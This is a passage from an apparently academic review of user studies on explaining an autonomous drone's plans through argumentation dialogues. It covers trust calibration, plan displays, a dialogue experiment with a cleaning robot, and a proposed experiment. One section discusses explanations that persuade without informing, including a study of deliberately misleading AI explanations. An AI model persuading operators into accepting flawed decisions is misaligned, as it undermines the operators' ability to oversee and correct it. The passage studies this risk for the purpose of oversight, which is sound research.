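Each extended case adds an argument, after which the system again favours neither claim. In the political text, a politician says that a region would become poorer after independence, and a financial expert presents a document that shows the opposite. The moderator then mentions newer research that conflicts with the document. In the weather and car texts, the added argument undercuts the reason for trusting the second source, and in the romance text it rebuts that reason.

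The researchers recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 366 people who began, 199 failed an English test and six more dropped out. The remaining 161 each read one text, so each text had only 16 to 25 readers. Each reader answered that the first source was right, that the second was right, or that they couldn't tell. The answers the theory predicts are in bold.

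| Text | First source | Second source | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, base | 5% | **50%** | 45% |
| Politics, base | 5% | **63%** | 32% |
| Car, base | 0% | **68%** | 32% |
| Romance, base | 13% | **69%** | 19% |
| Weather, extended | 16% | 21% | **63%** |
| Politics, extended | 21% | 11% | **68%** |
| Car, extended | 24% | 24% | **52%** |
| Romance, extended | 48% | 36% | **16%** |

The predicted answer was the most common one in seven of the eight texts. In the base cases, 48 of the 77 readers (62%) gave the predicted answer. In the extended cases, the percentages correspond to 40 undecided readers out of 84 (48%), the largest group but not a majority. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren nevertheless regarded their hypotheses as confirmed, including the one that a majority would be undecided in the extended cases.

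The romance text caused most of the shortfall. When the added argument removed the reason to prefer the second source, 12 of the 25 readers sided with the first source and nine with the second, instead of becoming undecided. The researchers suggest that romance is a subjective topic in which people have a lot at stake. However, this was also the only text in which the added argument rebutted the preference, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the topic from that of the logical form.

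The romance base case is odd too, although readers reached the predicted verdict. They also rated how much they agreed that the second source was more trustworthy, and the median was only 2 out of 7, compared with 6.5 for the car text, which has the same logical form. Most readers of the romance text therefore accepted the predicted claim but rejected the theory's reason for it. An operator could similarly have a different reason for agreeing that the drone should fly to airfield B, and asking only about the verdict would not reveal this.

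The weather text also has the same form as the car text, but in the base case nine of its 20 readers (45%) couldn't tell who was right, compared with seven of the car text's 22. That difference could be chance, and the base cases as a whole didn't differ significantly. The reasons people gave are better evidence that they used what they already knew about forecasts. Most of the undecided readers of the weather text gave a reason specific to the topic. One wrote, "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." Undecided readers of the car text mostly said that they lacked information.

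Cerutti later criticized the experiment in *On Scientific Enquiry and Computational Argumentation*, pointing out that other texts could have served the same purpose and that different audiences need different amounts of explanation. The weather text, for example, could have started with the forecast of a dry day and then called the other broadcaster untrustworthy. This version might well have convinced more readers, but it would also have changed the evidence, because an untrustworthy source is worse than a less accurate one.

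He adds that the texts reported what each broadcaster had said but left out the reasoning. They didn't state that it should therefore rain or stay dry, that the two forecasts conflict, or that the more accurate one should prevail. Readers had to work this out themselves, whereas a proof dialogue would present at least some of these steps.

A drone operator's background knowledge can lead them to judge an argument differently from what the theory predicts. They may reject a sound argument because they generally distrust sensors, or they may know something relevant that the rule base lacks. Disagreement with the theory can therefore be a sign of a missing rule. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren recommend that designers take such implicit knowledge into account.

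### Showing people the graph

Drawing arguments as a graph might help people follow their structure. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested this on 98 master's students in Belgrade. After a short tutorial, the students rated the strength of arguments in 16 tasks. One group saw only the text, and the other also saw the graph. Vesic and colleagues checked how often the ratings obeyed principles from theories that give arguments degrees of strength.

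| Principle | What it requires | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Unrelated new arguments don't change the ranking. | 73% | 89% |
| Anonymity within tasks | Arguments in equivalent positions in one graph are equally strong. | 72% | 91% |
| Anonymity between tasks | Graphs of the same shape get the same ranking, whatever the topic. | 25% | 64% |
| Void precedence | An argument without attackers is stronger than any argument with attackers. | 47% | 73% |
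| Maximality | An argument without attackers gets the highest rating. | 39% | 57% |

The students who saw the graph did better on all 44 measures, and the difference was significant on 27 of them. The largest gain was in anonymity between tasks, the principle that most directly excludes background knowledge. In most pairs of tasks with the same structure, students who saw only the text treated the two tasks differently. The graph seems to have drawn students' attention to the structure and away from the subject matter.

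This is not always an improvement. Maximality, for instance, requires full marks for any claim that nobody in the text disputes, even if the reader has good reason to doubt it. Void precedence also goes beyond the grounded semantics. Students who rated the reply higher than the argument it reinstates followed void precedence, but the grounded semantics accepts both without ranking them.

Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, found no such benefit in a much larger study. They asked 1,048 people, mostly in Britain, to rate three arguments from 1 to 5, with or without a graph. In one version, the first argument was that it won't rain today. The objection was that there are clouds, so it will rain, and the reply was that these are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain.

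Petrović and colleagues counted participants as complying with simple reinstatement if they rated the first argument above the objection and no higher than the reply. Only 10.3% to 16.5% of participants in the four groups complied, and the graph made no significant difference. Random ratings would satisfy this condition 16% of the time. On average, though, participants rated the reply highest, the objection second and the first argument lowest, so they weren't answering at random.

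These results don't contradict those from Dubai, where the question was whether a reply raised confidence in the first argument, not whether it ended up above the objection. Petrović and colleagues suggest their first argument did badly because it was a bare claim, while the objection and the reply both gave reasons. They also think people may need a tutorial like the one in Belgrade before a graph can help them.

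How people rate bare claims matters for the drone because its main argument, *Fly-B*, is a default that gives no reason to choose airfield B. An operator might agree that airfield A and the base are out of reach and still find the case for B weak. The drone could help by adding a positive reason, such as a suitable runway at B, if its rules contain one.

In the other version of the study, the objection recommended natural water over laboratory-made water, and the reply was that the two are chemically identical. This reply averaged about 3.6, compared with 4.1 for the one about cumulus clouds, although nothing in either text attacked the reply. Petrović and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards natural things. But they used only one text of each kind, so other differences between the texts could also explain it.

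### From judging a text to taking part in a dialogue

In all these experiments, people judged arguments that somebody else had selected. They couldn't raise their own objections, ask what supported a premise or correct a factual error. An operator talking to the drone can do at least some of these things. The operator may find a conclusion more convincing after testing it this way, or less convincing if the drone can't answer the most important objection.

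The group discussion in Luxembourg came closest to a conversation, but the students talked to each other, not to a system defending a claim. Researchers could test the game itself by having people play the opponent and asking them, after each concession the rules require, whether they really agree. The results on reinstatement suggest that many would concede *Fly-B* with less confidence than the label "in" implies.

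## Effects on understanding and trust

After the ten-move discussion, an operator may feel satisfied with the drone's reasons but still be unable to spot its next mistake. An explanation can succeed or fail in four ways, and each needs its own measurement.

| Outcome | What it means for the drone's operator | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | The operator believes they know why the drone is flying to airfield B. | ratings by the operator |
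| Prediction and correction | The operator can tell where the drone would fly if visibility at A improved, and which fact to delete if one is false. | questions and tasks with right answers |
| Joint performance | The operator and the drone together choose better landing sites. | results of the shared task |
| Calibrated trust | The operator accepts the drone's good choices and stops its bad ones. | acceptance of good choices compared with acceptance of bad ones |

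An operator who is better at telling good plans from bad ones can still make fewer right decisions. Suppose the drone chooses well on 90 flights out of 100. An operator who confirms every flight makes 90 right decisions. A more discerning operator who confirms 72 of the good flights and stops seven of the ten bad ones makes only 79. But if a needless refusal does one unit of harm and a bad landing does ten, the discerning operator does better, with 48 units of harm against 100.

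Many studies measure trust by asking people how much they agree with a statement such as "I trust the system". Reliance is what people do, for instance whether they confirm the flight. A higher average rating isn't evidence of calibrated trust unless the study also includes cases where the system is wrong.

### No direct test so far

The Aberdeen team wrote in their 2020 chapter that their approach still needed a full user evaluation. No experiment published since then appears to have had users take part in a proof dialogue about an agent's plan, either with the prototype's Grounded Persuasion Game or with its successor. The available evidence comes from studies of plan displays, other kinds of dialogue and written explanations.

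### Finding information in a plan

The project did test its drawings of plans. In *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2016) ran online experiments meant to imitate operators who have to deal with interruptions. Participants had 20 seconds to memorize eight words, answered questions about a plan, and then wrote down the words they remembered.

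In one experiment, 67 people studied a plan for delivering four objects by truck and aeroplane. They then answered ten questions, some of which required them to predict consequences, such as whether the drum could still reach its destination if a certain truck broke down. One group saw the whole plan. A second group could select an object, and the program would highlight the steps that concerned it, including the preparatory ones. For a third group, the program also hid the other steps.

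| Display | Average correct answers out of 10 | Average adjusted for working memory |
|---|---|---|
| whole plan | 5.73 | 5.23 |
| irrelevant steps hidden | 5.81 | 5.67 |
| relevant steps highlighted | 6.42 | 6.55 |

The unadjusted averages did not differ significantly. When Tintarev and Masthoff adjusted for how many digits each participant could remember, highlighting was significantly better than the plain plan, but hiding steps was not. This evidence is weaker than the 2020 chapter suggests when it summarizes the work as showing that highlighting helps and hiding doesn't. The adjustment came after the planned comparison had found no significant difference, and the effect of the display varied with participants' memory, so highlighting may help some operators much more than others.

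A laboratory experiment gave a clearer result about speed. The analysis covered 35 psychology students, who judged whether statements such as "Give some grapes to Mary" were true of a small plan. They typically took about 2.6 seconds when the program highlighted the relevant steps and 3.0 seconds when it highlighted nothing. Tintarev and Masthoff also report fewer errors with helpful highlighting, but the average error rate rounds to 5% in both cases. For two of the three comparisons, the printed error statistics repeat those for response times.

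When the program highlighted the wrong steps, the error rate was 8%. Students made the most errors when a statement was true but the program had highlighted other steps. Tintarev and Masthoff think the students had learned to expect the answer in the highlighted part. This is a small example of miscalibrated reliance. A drone's explanation could have the same effect if it drew the operator's attention to the weather when the real problem was a closed runway.

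In another of their experiments, 66 people read a plan as text, either fully visible or with steps they had to click to expand. Those who saw the full text answered about 5.2 of six questions correctly, compared with about 4.6 for those who had to click. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that interaction helped. This is a reason for caution about any explanation that reveals its content only on request, including a proof dialogue, where operators have to ask before they see most of the reasons.

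None of these displays gave reasons for a choice or allowed a conversation. The experiments tested the drawing at the top of the Aberdeen software's screen, not the dialogue below it.

### Asking questions or reading one message

The user study of DR-Arg by Vasileiou and colleagues is the closest available test of an explanatory argument dialogue. Participants imagined they had bought a cleaning robot called Roomie, which showed a "disconnected" warning. Its app reported a connection, the cable was in place, and a flashing light suggested the internet port was in use.

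All participants asked Roomie why it was disconnected. One group then received a single message, which a program had computed from the information in their introduction. The other group could pick from four follow-up questions that challenged Roomie's answers. Roomie replied to each with a counterargument, and participants could stop at any time. Afterwards, everyone answered four multiple-choice questions about what was wrong, with a bonus for correct answers, and rated their agreement with three statements about the explanations.

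| Group | People | Comprehension, out of 4 | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| single message | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| of these, asked one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| of these, asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The dialogue group did significantly better on both measures. The comprehension questions had right answers, so this is evidence that participants actually understood more, rather than just feeling that they did. Knowing the reasons for a choice, such as an expired licence and a low battery, also lets people know what to fix.

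The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the dialogue from the effect of additional information. The four comprehension questions concerned four different faults, and the dialogue gave participants more chances to learn about them. A longer message that listed all four might have worked just as well. Participants also chose how many questions to ask, so those who asked more may simply have been more interested.

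The single-message group scored 0.30, which is strangely low because each question had four options and random guessing would give an average of 1.0. Some of the wrong options matched misleading clues in the introduction, for example that the light was flashing because the port was in use. The message apparently didn't correct these false impressions, so it is a weak baseline. The satisfaction scores are also hard to compare, because one of the three statements was that the participant would have liked to ask more questions.

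As in a proof dialogue, users raised objections and the agent, Roomie, answered them. However, users chose their objections from a menu and couldn't correct Roomie, and no rule required them to concede anything. The study had no version in which Roomie gave a false explanation, so it couldn't measure calibrated trust.

Participants in a user study of dialogue rules by Shaheen and colleagues thought that separate requests for explanations, justifications and clarifications made communication clearer and let them be more assertive. They also thought that having no move for open disagreement helped them cooperate. These are opinions about a game in which experts look for an answer together. A drone operator has a different task, and a rule that discourages disagreement could make it harder to find the drone's mistakes.

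### Planning with the system

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 131 participants asked a system questions to improve a plan for a family's afternoon. The afternoon was too short for all 19 possible goals. Each goal was worth points, which only the participants knew, and a bonus payment depended on the total. The system could tell them which goals conflicted, for instance that cooking dinner would mean missing the children's sports match, but they had to decide what to give up.

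One group chose from a fixed list of questions and received template answers. The other could type questions freely or click on suggestions, and a language model translated between English and the program that computed the conflicts.

| | Templates (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average points, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 points | 9 | 10 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
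| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

People with the language model rated the explanations significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and making the task easier. Their plans were not significantly better, however, so a designer who looked only at the ratings would overestimate what the experiment showed. The spread of the scores is compatible with anything from a true disadvantage of about one point for the language model to an advantage of almost two.

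In the language-model group, but not the template group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that people who engaged more with the conversational version performed better, but more motivated participants may both ask more and plan better. One question to the language model could trigger several queries, so its users' 11.4 questions amounted to about 42 queries.

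The researchers checked 100 of the typed or selected questions, and the model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure whether its summaries of the answers were accurate. They did not include a comparison group that received no explanations, because an earlier study had found explanations of this kind more effective than none.

This system resembles a proof dialogue in that a formal program computes the answers and the user decides what to ask next. But the answers describe conflicts between goals, and neither side defends a claim. The comparison mostly concerns how people ask questions and receive answers. For the drone, it suggests that operators might prefer a language model to templates without making better decisions.

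Sklar and Azhar (2015), in *Argumentation-Based Dialogue Games for Shared Control in Human-Robot Systems*, investigated dialogues in which a person and a robot can exchange reasons and either can take the initiative. Their wider programme of experiments uses a treasure hunt to compare teams in which the person gives orders and the robot carries them out with teams in which the two discuss what to do and share the decision.

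This resembles the Aberdeen project in that both sides can contribute knowledge and the outcome affects a joint task. But here the discussion is used to reach a decision, whereas a proof dialogue tests whether the rules support a decision the agent has already made. The two kinds of team differ in who decides as well as in how much they talk, so if the second kind found more treasure, the cause could be the robot's share in the decisions rather than the arguments. A fair test of explanation would keep the operator's authority the same and change only the dialogue.

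### Explanations and reported trust

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) included a group that received no explanation. A second group received a full explanation of an action, and a third received a contrastive explanation, which gives only the reasons for choosing that action over a certain alternative. In one example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague is out of her office. The contrastive explanation of why it didn't take someone else's card has two: its own card was available, and it prefers to use its own.

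Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. They rated their trust in each system and judged whether it had done the right thing. Those who received explanations also rated their understanding. Winikoff analysed 104 of 161 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks and another 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent. The second exclusion may have biased the results, because it depended on an outcome the study measured.

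Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, but had no clear benefit over giving no explanation. On a five-point scale, the median trust ratings for the two systems were 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations and between 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones, and both differences were significant. Without any explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, which didn't differ significantly from the ratings with either type of explanation.

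In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the agent had acted correctly than people who had read none. The agents had acted correctly, so the lower confidence was unwarranted. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or too complicated. He also cites an earlier study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation.

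The evidence on understanding is weaker. Contrastive explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.04). If there were no real effect and the six tests were independent, at least one would still reach the usual 0.05 threshold about a quarter of the time. The study did not test understanding by asking participants to predict what the agent would do next.

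Questions such as "Why airfield B and not the base?" also ask for a contrast, so the results are relevant to them. The choice of alternative matters. In one pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation was based on the assumption that participants wondered why the robot hadn't tossed the pancake in the air, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind, which operators do in a proof dialogue when they ask why the drone rejected the base.

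In other respects the study was far from a proof dialogue, since participants read fixed texts and couldn't object. Because the agents made no mistakes, the experiment also can't show whether contrastive explanations would raise trust in a faulty agent as much.

### Could a dialogue persuade without informing?

A proof dialogue could persuade an operator even if the drone's reasoning is flawed. The drone aims to win, and the dialogue's rules require the operator to concede once the drone has answered every objection. If one of the drone's own rules or facts is false, it can defend a bad landing site as easily as a good one.

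One experiment suggests that many people wouldn't notice if an explanation were deliberately misleading. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI system's answer and a short explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations in various styles, and the researchers removed the least convincing ones. After each question, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason.

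| Participant's stated reason | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, and in these cases they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as correct ones. The most effective misleading explanations sounded like an expert, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. A drone reporting visibility and equipment at an airfield would sound similar.

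The near-equal trust ratings in the first row somewhat exaggerate the problem, because people who recognized an error from what they already knew would probably have given their own knowledge as the reason, and so would not appear in that row. When the two rows are weighted by how often people gave each reason, average trust is about 4.5 for wrong answers and 4.9 for correct ones, so people could tell the difference to some extent, but not well.

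The experiment also differs from a conversation with the drone. The explanations of wrong answers were intentionally deceptive, three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and participants only gave ratings and didn't have to act on them. Most importantly, participants couldn't question the explanation.

The best reply to the objection rests on this last difference. In a dialogue, the drone has to make definite claims, such as that airfield A has no instrument landing system, and an operator who knows better can object or, in the Aberdeen software, delete the false fact. The second row of the table gives this reply some support, since people who relied on their own knowledge did distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A dialogue that invites objections might encourage more people to use what they know, although Fan and colleagues did not test this.

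However, being able to object protects only people who do so and have something relevant to say. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, half the conversations with the language model ended after one question and one answer. In the Roomie experiment, 11 of the 48 people in the dialogue group asked only one question. Also, an operator who knows nothing about airfield A can't dispute the claim about its equipment.

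Unsuccessful objections could even make the problem worse. An operator who challenges the drone about airfield A and the base, and gets a good answer both times, may become more confident in the plan. This confidence is reasonable if the objections covered the points where the plan was likely to fail. But if the real fault is that airfield B is closed, the operator has become more confident without learning about the closure. None of these experiments can show whether this happens often enough to outweigh the benefit of corrections.

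### An experiment that could tell

To test whether a proof dialogue informs people or only persuades them, an experiment has to vary both the quality of the drone's reasons and how people receive them. Participants could play the operator, decide whether to confirm or stop each of a series of flights, and earn a reward for correct decisions. The arguments would control the drone's choices, so that questions about what it would do next had correct answers.

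Half of the flights would use a correct rule base and half a faulty one. Each participant would also have an independent source of information, such as a bulletin about the airfields, from which a careful reader could discover every fault. There would be three groups:

- **Dialogue**: participants play the opponent in the Grounded Discussion Game, with the moves in template English.
- **Static text**: each participant reads the transcript of a dialogue that someone in the first group had about the same flight, and can't ask anything.
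- **No explanation**: participants see only the drone's announcement of where it will fly.

The transcripts would avoid the problem that affected the Roomie experiment, because readers and players would receive the same information in the same words. Any difference between these two groups would then come from taking part. Another group could be allowed to delete facts and watch the drone choose again, which would show how much of the benefit comes from making corrections and how much from conversation alone.

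The main measure would be reliance, meaning how often participants confirm good and bad flights. The numbers below are invented to show how the results could distinguish the two possibilities.

| Result | Good flights confirmed | Bad flights confirmed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| static text | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| dialogue, if it only persuades | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| dialogue, if it informs | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

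People in both imagined dialogue groups confirm more of the good flights than readers of the static text do. An experiment with only good flights, like Winikoff's, could not reveal the difference between the two dialogue groups. Participants would also rate their understanding and trust, predict the drone's choice after a change in the facts, and name the fact or rule they would correct. Comparing these answers with their decisions would show whether the people who feel best informed are the ones who catch the mistakes. Researchers should also record participants' general trust in technology beforehand, since it correlated with trust in both of Winikoff's systems (0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone).

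If each participant judged one bad flight, the experiment would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in confirmations from 40% to 20%, and about 350 per group to detect a fall to 30%. Having each person judge several flights would reduce these numbers, but not proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. A follow-up should make faults rare, since people who expect half the flights to be bad will be more suspicious than an operator whose drone is nearly always right.

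The faulty rule bases should contain different kinds of fault, and the analysis should keep them separate. If the rule base wrongly lists airfield A as having no instrument landing system, a dialogue about A will bring up the error, and an operator who has read the bulletin can notice it. A rule with the wrong strength is harder to find, because the operator sees its effects but not the strength itself. If the rule base has no information about the closure of airfield B, the drone won't mention it. If operators who have talked to the drone confirm flights to B more often than those who saw only the announcement, that would suggest the dialogue persuaded them without informing them.
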